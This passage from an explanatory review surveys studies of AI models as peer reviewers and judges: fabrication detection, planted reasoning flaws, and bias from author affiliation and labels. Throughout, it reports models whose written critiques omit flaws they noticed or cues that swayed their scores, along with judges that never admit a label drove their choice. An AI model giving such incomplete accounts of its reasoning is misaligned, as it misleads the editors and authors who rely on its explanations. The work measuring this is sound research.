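| o3 | 81.6% | 44.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.0% | 8.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |

Only o3 did much better than guessing, with 67% of its labels correct when it checked for fabrication as part of a review. When checking was its only task, o3 labeled nearly every paper fabricated. In both versions, o4-mini flagged real papers as fabricated more often than it flagged fabricated ones.

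The wording of the task may have contributed to the false alarms. The prompt asked reviewers to detect AI-generated content, but the two labels were "Non-Fabricated" and "AI-Fabricated". A researcher can run a real experiment and have a language model write it up, so a reviewer that noticed machine-written prose in such a paper might reasonably have been unsure which label to choose.

The ordinary reviews had a similar problem. In the mixed set, half of which was real, 57.3% of papers were flagged by at least one reviewer. The highest figure for any of the six entirely fabricated sets was 51.7%. If the reviewers flagged the fabricated papers in the mixed set no more often than that, they must have flagged at least about 63% of the real ones. The sample of fabricated papers may have been unusual, but this suggests that AI reviewers raised integrity concerns about real ICLR submissions at least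 as often as about fabricated ones. Many of these concerns may have been routine remarks not meant as accusations. With the check added, for instance, o3's critiques raised an integrity concern about 84 papers, but o3 labelled only about 62 as fabricated.

If so, many of the scores that conflict with their critiques are less alarming than they appear, but the critiques still mislead anyone who reads them as explanations of the scores.

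### Letting a flag block acceptance

Jiang and colleagues recommend that venues not accept a paper with an integrity flag unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. They also want a human to look at every flagged submission and the venue to keep a log of the evidence. Under these rules, the critique would affect the decision regardless of how the reviewer arrived at its score.

The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 2% of them fabricated, and o3 labels them as accurately as it did when checking within a review. It would flag about 163 of the 200 fabricated papers and 4,400 of the 9,800 real ones. Senior reviewers would have to clear 27 real papers for every fabricated one they caught. They could save time by checking only flagged papers that would otherwise be accepted, but many honest authors would still have to answer an accusation.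 If one reviewer's flag were enough to flag a paper, as in the 86.0% figure above, most submissions would need an override.

A milder option is to state in the scoring instructions how fabrication should affect the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, where AI agents reviewed 117 papers written by AI agents. Their guidelines define a score of 0 as a rejection for fabricated or trivial work, and the reviewers could inspect the code and logs behind each paper. All three reviewers with this access gave one paper on differential privacy a 0, while a separate AI reviewer that read only the manuscript gave it 5.3 out of 10.

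It was the only paper to get 0 from all three. Yet when the researchers checked the files themselves, they found that the paper did not match its own code or results in 31% of cases for Claude Code, 5% for Codex and 77% for Kimi Code. Some of these mismatches were only differences in settings, and the reviewers may have missed others or decided they weren't fabrication. The researchers don't report how often a reviewer noted a mismatch and then gave a higher score than the guidelines called for.

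Access to the files should at least make the flags more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2026) on detecting hidden flaws in the methods of AI-run research. Audits based on the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, which is close to chance on a balanced set. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the auditor also had the records of the work. A blocking rule therefore makes much more sense when the reviewer has those records.

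### Human reviewers with the code in front of them

Human reviewers in a similar position very rarely flagged a paper and still recommended accepting it. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that wrote 166 machine learning papers. Volunteers with reviewing experience wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers and, for the integrity audit, checked each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output. In 74.5% of the reviews, they disclosed some help from a language model, mostly for polishing and summarising.

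The ratings used the ICLR scale, on which 6 is the threshold for acceptance. No review gave more than a 6.

| Rating | Reviews | Reviews with an integrity flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 (43.5%) |
| 2 | 121 | 27 (22.3%) |
| 4 | 88 | 9 (10.2%) |
| 6 | 50 | 1 (2.0%) |

These figures allow the comparison that is missing from *BadScientist*. One of the 47 reviews with a flag (2%) gave an acceptance-level rating, compared with 49 of the 235 without one (21%). Formal flags were therefore associated with low ratings, although the direction of influence is uncertain. A reviewer who found invented numbers would naturally rate the paper lower, but one who already disliked a paper might also have searched its files more thoroughly. All the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and the review standard told them not to assume good faith.

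This 2% isn't directly comparable to o3's 34%, because a FARS flag was a formal finding. Under the standard, reviewers were supposed to record a violation only for deception or for claims that the files contradicted, and to treat other problems as ordinary weaknesses. A language model later read the full reviews and found that 124 of them (44.0%) described some kind of integrity problem, compared with 47 that had a formal flag. This broader count is closer to what GPT-5 checked for in *BadScientist*. Tang and colleagues don't break it down by rating, but 50 reviews gave a 6, so the human conflict rate on the broader measure could be as high as 40% (50 of 124).

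The volunteers in the audit distinguished between serious and minor problems. Of the reviews that mentioned nonexistent methods or baselines, 20 of 22 also recorded a violation, as did 16 of the 21 that mentioned fabricated results, but only 4 of the 31 that mentioned vague or formulaic reasoning. If an AI reviewer's text only raises "integrity concerns", an editor can't tell whether the problem is serious or minor.

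One FARS paper, on choosing attention layers in language models, also shows what an override might involve. It received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and one reviewer flagged problems in the files. The team later submitted it and two other papers to the preprint server arXiv. People first checked each paper's facts, citations and consistency with the files. They left the reported results unchanged.

### Newer models

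The three reviewers in *BadScientist* date from 2025, and current models are much more capable. No one seems to have published a rerun with newer models. Papers from November 2026, such as *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), still cite the original results as evidence that AI reviewers identify integrity concerns and give favourable scores anyway.

The closest thing to an update is *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), which tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on 60 recent papers. It planted flaws in real papers instead of using wholly invented ones, and compared each altered paper with the original. When the researchers changed five numbers to contradict the rest of the paper, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. Quoting a wrong value doesn't prove that the reviewer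 knew it was wrong, because the count includes values repeated in a review's summary.

The scores barely responded to much larger changes either. Nguyen and Bagci also removed the experiments section and every table from each paper, and none of the three models lowered its score by as much as 10 points on average. They had planned to count a reviewer in their main test only if its score fell by at least 10 points on this version, so by their own rule the test was inconclusive. When removing a paper's evidence has so little effect on a reviewer's score, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer is ignoring a particular concern.

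## Papers with deliberately broken reasoning

A reviewer with only the PDF can check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results, even though it often can't tell whether those results are invented. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether AI reviewers do this. They made copies of accepted papers in which one step of the argument no longer held, then compared the reviews of each copy with the review of the original.

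### Breaking one step of the argument

Dycke and Gurevych treat a paper's research logic as a hierarchy. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding, which is the paper's claimed contribution. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but checking the later steps mostly takes careful reading.

GPT-4o-mini extracted this hierarchy from each paper and broke one step connected to the most important finding. It then edited the passages, tables or captions that mentioned that step, making 2.6 edits per copy on average. There were three kinds of break:

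- **Finding.** The model turned a correlation into a causal claim, reversed cause and effect, or removed a condition.
- **Conclusion.** The model added a claim that no experiment supported. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and its altered copy also mentioned "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- **Result.** The model weakened or negated a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. In one paper, it changed a consistency score for ChatGPT from 0.907 to 0.807.

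As a control, another model made harmless edits to other copies. It switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. The final set had 391 copies with broken reasoning and 540 with harmless edits, made from 133 papers from ACL, EMNLP, NeurIPS and ICLR.

Three language-processing researchers checked a sample of 92 broken copies and judged that the edits had made 90.2% of them less sound. But their agreement on this question was low, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

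### The average treatment effect

An average treatment effect is the mean difference between outcomes with a treatment and without it. Here the treatment is the edit. For n papers,

ATE = (1/n) × Σ [S(pᵢ′) − S(pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the original of paper i, pᵢ′ is the edited copy and S is the score. A patient in a drug trial usually gets either the drug or the placebo, but an AI reviewer can review both versions of a paper with no memory of the other.

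Suppose a reviewer gives three papers these invented scores:

| Paper | Original | Broken logic | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Breaking the logic changes the scores by −2, 0 and −1, an average of −1. The harmless edits change them by 0, +1 and −1, an average of 0. Broken logic therefore lowers scores by one point more on average than harmless edits do. Paper C alone would be misleading, because its score drops by one point with either edit.

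Dycke and Gurevych calculated this effect for the score and for two properties of the critique: how many soundness-related topics it discussed and what share of its statements were positive. If a reviewer notices broken logic and takes it seriously, its critique should dwell more on soundness and become less positive, and its score should fall. To rank reviewers, they expressed the gap between the two kinds of edit as a multiple of the usual variation under harmless edits:

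z = |ATE(broken) − ATE(harmless)| / σ(harmless)

In the invented example, the harmless changes have a standard deviation of 1, so z is also 1.

### Neither the critique nor the score moved

The study tested 12 AI reviewers. Nine paired an ordinary model with a reviewing prompt: GPT-4.1 with one prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models with two prompts each. The other three were TreeReviewer, in which several model instances work together, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which were trained on peer reviews.

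None of the 12 AI reviewers responded significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. Averaged over the measures, z ranged from 0.018 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.126 for Reviewer2. The closest result to significance was a change in the tone of one DeepSeek model's critiques, whose p-value rose from 0.011 to 0.068 after correction for the number of reviewers tested. For scores, the lowest corrected p-value was 0.380, for GPT-4.1.

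Breaking a paper's reasoning left both the critique and the score about where they were, so the reviewers probably didn't notice most of the flaws. If only the critique had changed, the reviewers would have been ignoring a concern they had raised. A change in the score alone would have pointed to an unstated reason, but the reviewing prompts made that less likely by telling the ordinary models to make their scores match their written assessments.

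The study found no significant effect, but it could have missed a small one. By a rough calculation, samples of this size would usually be enough to detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, before any correction for multiple tests. If a reviewer's scores typically varied by a point between copies, and it noticed one flaw in ten and deducted a full point each time, its average score would drop by 0.1 points, which the study could easily miss. The results suggest that the reviewers don't usually catch and penalise such flaws, but some of the 12 may have done so occasionally.

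The measures of the critique are also coarse. If a reviewer replaced a comment about weak baselines with one about the planted flaw, the number of soundness topics would stay the same. Some reviewers may not have seen the flaw, because the researchers dropped appendices and cut long papers to fit each model's context window.

To check that their measures could detect a response to a flaw, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always responded. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original, and for broken copies it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. Its z was 1.702, and all three measures changed significantly. However, this was an easy test, because its reviews of the original and harmless copies shared 96% of their statements. For the real reviewers they checked, the overlap was between 27% and 57%. These reviewers often wrote substantially different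 critiques when only the spelling or layout differed, which makes a response to one flaw much harder to detect.

The study also had no human reviewers, so it can't show how far the scores should have fallen. One altered paper claimed that its method outperformed "all existing models", though it had beaten only earlier speech models and text-only baselines. Many reviewers would consider that ordinary overclaiming and deduct little for it.

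### Does a review have to mention the flaw?

Dycke and Gurevych expect broken logic to make reviews more critical on average, even if some reviews never mention it. They argue against the simpler test of counting how many reviews mention the planted flaw, because a reviewer weighs many things and can't list every concern. For instance, a reviewer might mention a lack of novelty and leave out a problem with the method.

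Human reviews are selective. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sorted the comments on 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers into 23 subcategories. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.1 of them, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, human reviews named only 31% of a pool of critical flaws, compared with 64% for Reviewer2.

Lack of space is a less convincing explanation when an AI reviewer fails to mention a flaw in a paper's main finding, because AI reviews can be long. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 returned 512 comments on them, or about 51 per paper.

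Yet AI reviewers do sometimes leave out flaws they have noticed. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) built a reviewer that logs claims, questions and notes as it reads, and tested it on 115 of the papers from the earlier study. Its reviews named 27% of the broken conclusions planted in those papers. The researchers then examined 50 that the reviews had missed. For 44% of these, the log recorded the inconsistency but the final review listed other weaknesses instead. Together, these figures suggest that the system noticed about 59% of the broken conclusions and reported fewer than half of those it noticed.

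A flaw's absence from the critique is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer missed it. The most natural reading of the 2025 result is also less certain, since some of those reviewers may have noticed flaws and left them out of their critiques. Fang and colleagues don't compare scores for the original and broken versions, so it isn't known whether the omitted flaws still lowered the score, which would make them unstated reasons for it.

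Averages over noisy reviews can hide occasional detections. The other six systems that Fang and colleagues tested on these papers named between 2% and 21% of the flaws, which an average could easily miss. But counting mentions can overstate how many flaws reviews find. An LLM judge decided whether each review had found the flaw, and a human check showed that 12% of the detections it reported were wrong. Some were generic remarks, such as a request to discuss generalisability, that happened to touch on the altered claim.

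A better test would use both methods on the same pairs, recording whether the reviewer reports the flaw only in the broken copy and how much the score changes.

### Stronger reviewers in 2026

Newer models find many more planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on papers from eight fields with inserted mathematical errors, false claims, faulty reasoning and experimental mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) uses astrophysics and machine learning papers with planted errors at three levels of severity. The table shows the share of errors that the best and worst reviewers in each study found.

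| Study | Errors | Best reviewer | Worst reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Broken logic from the 2025 study | ProReviewer, 27% | CycleReviewer, 2% |
| Litvak | 100 errors in 10 psychology papers | GPT-5.5, 71% | Reviewer3, 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four types in 24 papers | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, 71.6% | 'coarse with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 12.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 errors in 15 papers | Skepthical, 70.6% | OpenReviewer-8B, 1.1% |
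| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 errors in 15 papers | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, 81.1% | OpenReviewer-8B, 1.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues planted reasoning errors, such as circular arguments and missing cases in proofs, that are among the closest to those in the 2025 study. GPT-5.5 caught 60% of them with a single prompt and 70% inside OpenAIReview, which goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. All four detection rates for these errors are multiples of 10%, so there may have been only about ten of them.

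Detailed instructions improved error detection more than access to tools did. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, with Claude Opus 4.7. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors and wrote no checking scripts. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and caught 61.0%. The same model with the same instructions but no tools caught 53.3%.

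These reviewers flagged errors selectively. On papers with no planted errors, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false, although flags about mathematics were much less reliable. The best systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors.

Many of the planted errors are easier to find than broken logic. A reviewer can catch a wrong digit by comparing two passages, and can sometimes recognise a misattributed method from memory. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 58% of citation errors in machine learning papers but only 18% in astrophysics, where the models seem to know the literature less well. Missing information is even harder to find. The seven errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were deletions. One of them removed a paper's statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported.

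Even so, the strongest AI reviewers now catch most planted errors when they have suitable instructions, so AI reviewers no longer fail in general to detect faulty reasoning. None of these studies tested a frontier model such as GPT-5.5 on the 2025 study's broken papers, so the improvement on that exact task is unknown.

There is much less evidence on whether planted errors lower current models' scores. Litvak, Nguyen and colleagues, and Zubeldia and colleagues measured only detection. The exception is the PaperAnchor study by Nguyen and Bagci, in which most reviews quoted at least one wrong number but scores barely fell. Nguyen and Bagci also made copies with the same five numbers deleted instead of altered. Opus 5.5 scored the two kinds of copy within 3 points of each other out of 100, so contradictory numbers affected its scores about as much as missing ones.

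This looks more like an ignored concern than an unnoticed flaw, which would mean that AI reviewers' main failure is no longer missing problems but giving them too little weight. But a reviewer can quote a number without recognising that it is wrong, and a few contradictory numbers may deserve only a small deduction if the correct values are still in the tables. A broken argument for a paper's main finding should lower the score much more, but none of the 2026 studies measured whether it does.

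## Author affiliation and other influences the critique does not mention

A planted flaw should lower a score, but an author's university should have no effect, because it changes nothing in the paper. In a cue test, researchers keep the paper fixed, change one detail irrelevant to its merit, and check whether the score changes. The detail may be a name, a job title, a filename, or a score given to the reviewer in advance.

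A critique may mention the cue that changed the score. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a 7 when its author is at MIT and a 6 when the same author is at a little-known university, and writes in the second critique that the university probably lacks computing power. The reason is unfair, but the reviewer has stated it. To find unstated influences, researchers therefore need to measure both the change in score and how often the critiques mention the cue.

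### University, seniority and publication record

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. Each prompt contained the full paper with one invented author at one university. The model wrote strengths, weaknesses and suggestions, then rated the paper from 1 to 10. Eight of the universities were highly ranked, such as MIT and Tsinghua, and eight were lower-ranked, such as Savannah State and the University of Lagos.

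All nine models favoured the stronger universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the widest gap. Among accepted papers, it gave the stronger university the higher score in 25.2% of comparisons and the weaker one in 7.4%, with ties in the rest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were only 1.7% and 1.1%.

The authors' names matched the university's country, so some of these comparisons also changed the author's apparent nationality. The university's rank probably mattered too. With Gemini, Texas A&M University–Kingsville won 8.6% of its comparisons with the stronger group and the University of Rostock won 11.5%, while every strong university won at least 24% of its comparisons with the weaker group.

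An author's career had a larger effect on some models. GPT-4o mini gave the higher score to an author with 100 publications at top venues in 35% to 52% of comparisons, depending on the university and on whether ICLR had accepted the paper, and to an author with no such publications in at most 1.6%. Gemini favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate in 40% to 48% of comparisons and the undergraduate in at most 6.3%. Random variation is unlikely to explain these gaps, because the models so rarely favoured the less established author. Other models responded much less. Ministral 8B, for example, favoured the longer publication record in 6% to 11% of comparisons.

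Author gender had no consistent effect on scores. On accepted papers with an MIT author, QwQ 32B scored women higher in 18.0% of comparisons and men higher in 12.2%. On rejected papers from the University of Gondar, Gemini scored men higher in 19.0% of comparisons and women higher in 13.3%.

### Preferences hidden by the printed score

A model that must print a whole number can have a preference too small to change it. *Justice in Judgment* therefore also calculates a soft rating, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

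soft rating = Σ r × p(r | paper, author details, critique)

Here r ranges from 1 to 10, and the critique is the one the model has just written. The invented example below shows two reviews of the same paper.

| Author's university | Probability of 5 | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Printed score | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Highly ranked | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 6 | 6.3 |

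The soft rating for the lower-ranked university is 5 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.60 + 7 × 0.10 = 5.8. For the highly ranked one, it is 5 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.60 + 7 × 0.35 = 6.3. The model prints a 6 in both reviews because it always prints its most probable score in this setup. If it instead sampled scores from these probabilities, the paper would get a 7 in 10% of reviews with the lower-ranked university and 35% with the highly ranked one. The average of many printed scores would then show the preference.

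The study calculated soft ratings for the seven models whose probabilities it could read. The table covers accepted papers.

| Model | Printed score: stronger university higher | Printed score: weaker university higher | Soft rating: stronger university higher | Soft rating: weaker university higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 56.8% | 27.7% |
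| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% | 9.4% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 49.8% | 29.6% |

Ministral's soft ratings usually favoured the stronger university, while its printed scores look nearly neutral because 94.2% of comparisons were ties. The researchers describe the bias in the soft ratings as much stronger, which is somewhat misleading. When ties are excluded, the stronger university won 74% of comparisons on printed scores and 72% on soft ratings. The soft ratings show about the same lean, but in many more papers.

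The study reports how often one soft rating was higher than the other, but not by how much. It rounds soft ratings to two decimal places, so the difference could be as small as 0.01 points. Each soft rating also depends on the critique written for that version of the paper, so the comparison can't separate the university's direct effect on the rating from its effect through the critique.

### When a university changes the verdict

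The researchers also checked whether author details changed the verdicts of four models. For each model, they set the acceptance threshold so that its acceptance rate for papers without author details matched the conference's. They then added an author from a stronger or weaker university.

| Model | Accept to reject, stronger | Accept to reject, weaker | Reject to accept, stronger | Reject to accept, weaker |
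|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.0% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

Most of these changes can't be due to prestige. Adding a strong university affiliation turned 19.0% of the smaller DeepSeek model's acceptances into rejections, and adding a weak one made QwQ more generous overall. Any author line seems to change some verdicts, perhaps because a different prompt leads to a different review. The difference between the stronger and weaker columns, 2 to 7 percentage points, is a better measure of the effect of rank. A difference of that size would still matter for borderline papers.

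### Did the critiques mention the university?

*Justice in Judgment* shows that author details moved scores. The researchers checked some of the reviews for references to affiliation and gave examples, but they did not report how often such references occurred. How often author details affected a score without being mentioned in the review can therefore only be inferred.

Some critiques did give the author's affiliation as a reason. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" and gave the paper a 6, compared with an 8 when the author was at Peking University. According to the study, Gemini often raised such concerns about weaker universities but never mentioned a strong one. If so, Gemini's critiques did not disclose any boost it gave papers from strong universities.

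Many of the examples from QwQ read more like visible reasoning than finished critiques. In one, the model wrote that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon, "which is a good sign". In another, it said it didn't recognise Dong A University as a top institution, "but that shouldn't bias the review". It gave the Dong A version of the paper a 6 and the MIT version a 7. A venue that passed on only the finished critique might leave out the only passage where the model mentioned the university.

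### Small penalties in a much larger sample

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested one model, GPT-4o mini, on ten papers from *PNAS*, a multidisciplinary journal. They paired each paper with 40 invented names at four universities: Harvard and Stanford, and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. Pairing universities by state avoids most of the problem with nationality. The model answered five separate prompts, acting as an editor in two and as a reviewer in three. They ran each combination 50 times and included some anonymous controls, which produced 402,500 responses in total.

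The editor gave papers from the less prestigious universities quality scores that were 1.0% lower, and the reviewer gave them scores that were 0.6% lower. For a paper that would otherwise score 80 out of 100, each penalty is less than one point. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The reviewer also recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often, but this difference was only just significant.

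On average, gender and race changed the quality scores by at most 0.3%, but a less prestigious university affiliation hurt women more than men. Relative to men, women's quality scores fell by 0.6% and their rejection rate rose by 1.6 percentage points. Both results remained statistically significant after correction.

The study's main finding is less certain. Showing any author's identity lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. But each prompt received only 500 anonymous responses, so the difference amounts to about eight or nine rejections, and some of it may be due to chance.

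Howell and colleagues counted the comments in each critique but reported no search for mentions of the author or university, so it is again an inference that the critiques left these influences unstated. The critiques also couldn't have influenced the scores, because the model wrote them in response to a separate prompt and didn't have them as input when scoring. Even if every critique had mentioned Harvard, the study couldn't show that the critique explained the score.

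If an author's affiliation influenced the score, a critique that doesn't mention it is an incomplete account of that score, whether or not the influence was reasonable. One could argue that affiliation is useful evidence when a reviewer can't check the experiments. Howell and colleagues reply that the paper's content was identical in every condition, so the affiliation added no information about it. That is true of their experiment, but a model reading one submission doesn't know that the author is invented.

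### When researchers counted the mentions

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs as judges choosing between two short texts, either factual answers or stories, with a label attached to each. The study measured how the models' choices changed when the researchers swapped the labels, and how often the models' explanations mentioned the labels.

| Judge and texts | Label | Shift in choices, percentage points | Explanations mentioning the label |
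|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

In most cases, the models' explanations almost never mentioned the labels that changed their choices. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no mentions at all. A mention also doesn't prove that a label had influence. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations of factual answers, but swapping that label barely changed its choices. Gender labels had little effect on any of the six models, and no explanation mentioned them.

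The judges had to state their choice before giving a brief reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice. A reviewer that writes a long critique before scoring might mention more of the cues that influence it. None of the studies described here on author details in paper reviews made the same two measurements.

### Newer models and a null result

Irrelevant labels still affect recent models, at least when the models judge writing. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, so that each document seemed to come from Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or had no named author. Each model rated each version 152 times.

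The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but the effect varied greatly between documents. Sonnet rated an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival model. For a book extract, the Claude label lowered the score by 0.56 points. Large effects in opposite directions can therefore average out to almost zero, which is a reason for caution about the small average gender effects above.

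Sonnet gave one of just three scores in 76% of its replies. The labels mostly changed how often it gave each score, which is the kind of preference a soft rating measures. Popov asked for a number and no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would mention the label. The models also rated the writing quality of short documents, not the scientific merit of research papers.

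*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found no affiliation effect when two open-weight models scored 165 papers. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.43 without author details, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with low-prestige ones. The other model's averages differed by at most 0.05 points. But these models' scores barely vary between papers, so a small preference was unlikely to change them. The low-prestige institutions were also fictitious, and a model may respond differently to an unknown name than to a real university it associates with weaker research.

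### Cues that change the decision and cues that change the explanation

A cue can change the explanation without changing the decision. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if irrelevant cues change neither. For fixed texts X, a label L, a decision r and an explanation e, this requires:

Pr(r | X, L) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, L] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as its tone. They call it outcome anchoring if the label changes the decision and rationale anchoring if the label changes the explanation. Both can be symptoms of rationalization bias, a tendency to give plausible explanations based on features that did not cause the decision.

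Affiliation with a famous university might raise a paper's score from 6 to 7 without changing the critique. It might also leave the score at 6 but change "thin experiments" to "focused experiments" in the critique. A reviewer that deducts a point for an obscure university and says so in its critique is honest, but it still violates both conditions because the affiliation changes both the score and the critique. Cue invariance therefore tests whether a cue influences the review, not whether the reviewer reports that influence.

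Tapwal and colleagues tested five small open-weight models as judges of summaries. In the main experiment, the same language model wrote both summaries in each pair, so their quality was similar, but one was labelled as coming from a language model and the other from older summarising software. The table shows how many times in 1,000 comparisons judges with a simple prompt chose summary 1.

| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as the language model's | Labels swapped | Uninformative labels |
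|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels clearly affected the judges' choices, but the judges weren't simply following the "language model" label. If they had been, they would have preferred summary 2 when the labels were swapped, yet every judge still chose summary 1 at least 750 times. The presence of labels may have made the judges prefer whichever summary was numbered 1. In a separate check with two identical summaries, the judges declared a tie at least 97.6% of the time despite different labels, so labels may matter mainly when there is at least a small difference between the summaries.

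The evidence on explanations is harder to interpret. When swapped labels left the decision unchanged, the explanations still differed from the unlabelled ones by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stated formula is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, which gives 0.5 for unrelated texts. Values this high would mean that two explanations of the same decision were close to opposites, which is implausible, so the reported values may come from a different formula. The study also did not measure how much a harmless change to the prompt might alter the explanations.

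The researchers tried two ways to prevent the labels from influencing judges. The first, asking judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, did not work. With this prompt, Gemma returned 840 ties without labels, but with labels it returned 215 and chose summary 1 in 680 comparisons. The second, Proof-Before-Preference, had judges write notes with supporting quotations, locked the notes, and then had judges score the summaries from the notes alone. With this method, Gemma returned 937 ties without labels and 925 with them.

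Most of those ties were probably right, since two human annotators each found more than 90 ties in a sample of 100 pairs. But a judge that always declared a tie would also be perfectly cue-invariant, so this result doesn't show that the method can resist labels and still recognise real differences in quality.

The two conditions and the idea of fixing the evidence before scoring apply to paper reviews with little change. The size of the effects does not carry over, because these were small models choosing between short, nearly equal texts, whereas a reviewer usually scores one long paper without comparing it to another. The closest parallel is a borderline paper, where a small influence can change the verdict. The failure of explicit criteria is also a warning for conferences, because ordinary review forms rely on them.

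### What blind review leaves in place

Howell and colleagues recommend blind review to counter bias from names and universities. It is easier to enforce for an AI reviewer, which receives only the text it is given. Author details can't directly affect the score if they are left out of that text.

The model may still guess who wrote the paper. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found that models could narrow a paper down to a few plausible authors from its title and abstract, even if it had appeared after their training. Neither result shows that a model makes such guesses while reviewing or that the guesses affect its scores.

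Style and length can still influence AI reviews when the author is hidden. The confident rewrites described earlier raised scores without any change of author, and Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, found that longer papers tended to get more favourable AI reviews. However, longer papers may also contain more experiments. Tapwal and colleagues isolated the effect of length better by padding one summary with redundant text. With the simple prompt, this moved 4% to 11% of decisions towards the padded summary, and 30% to 55% of explanations used language that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail.

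AI authorship may be another cue that remains after blinding, but the evidence conflicts. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by language models than to papers written by people. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews were not especially favorable to papers written with a model's help. Neither comparison held the research fixed, so differences in its quality could have affected both results.

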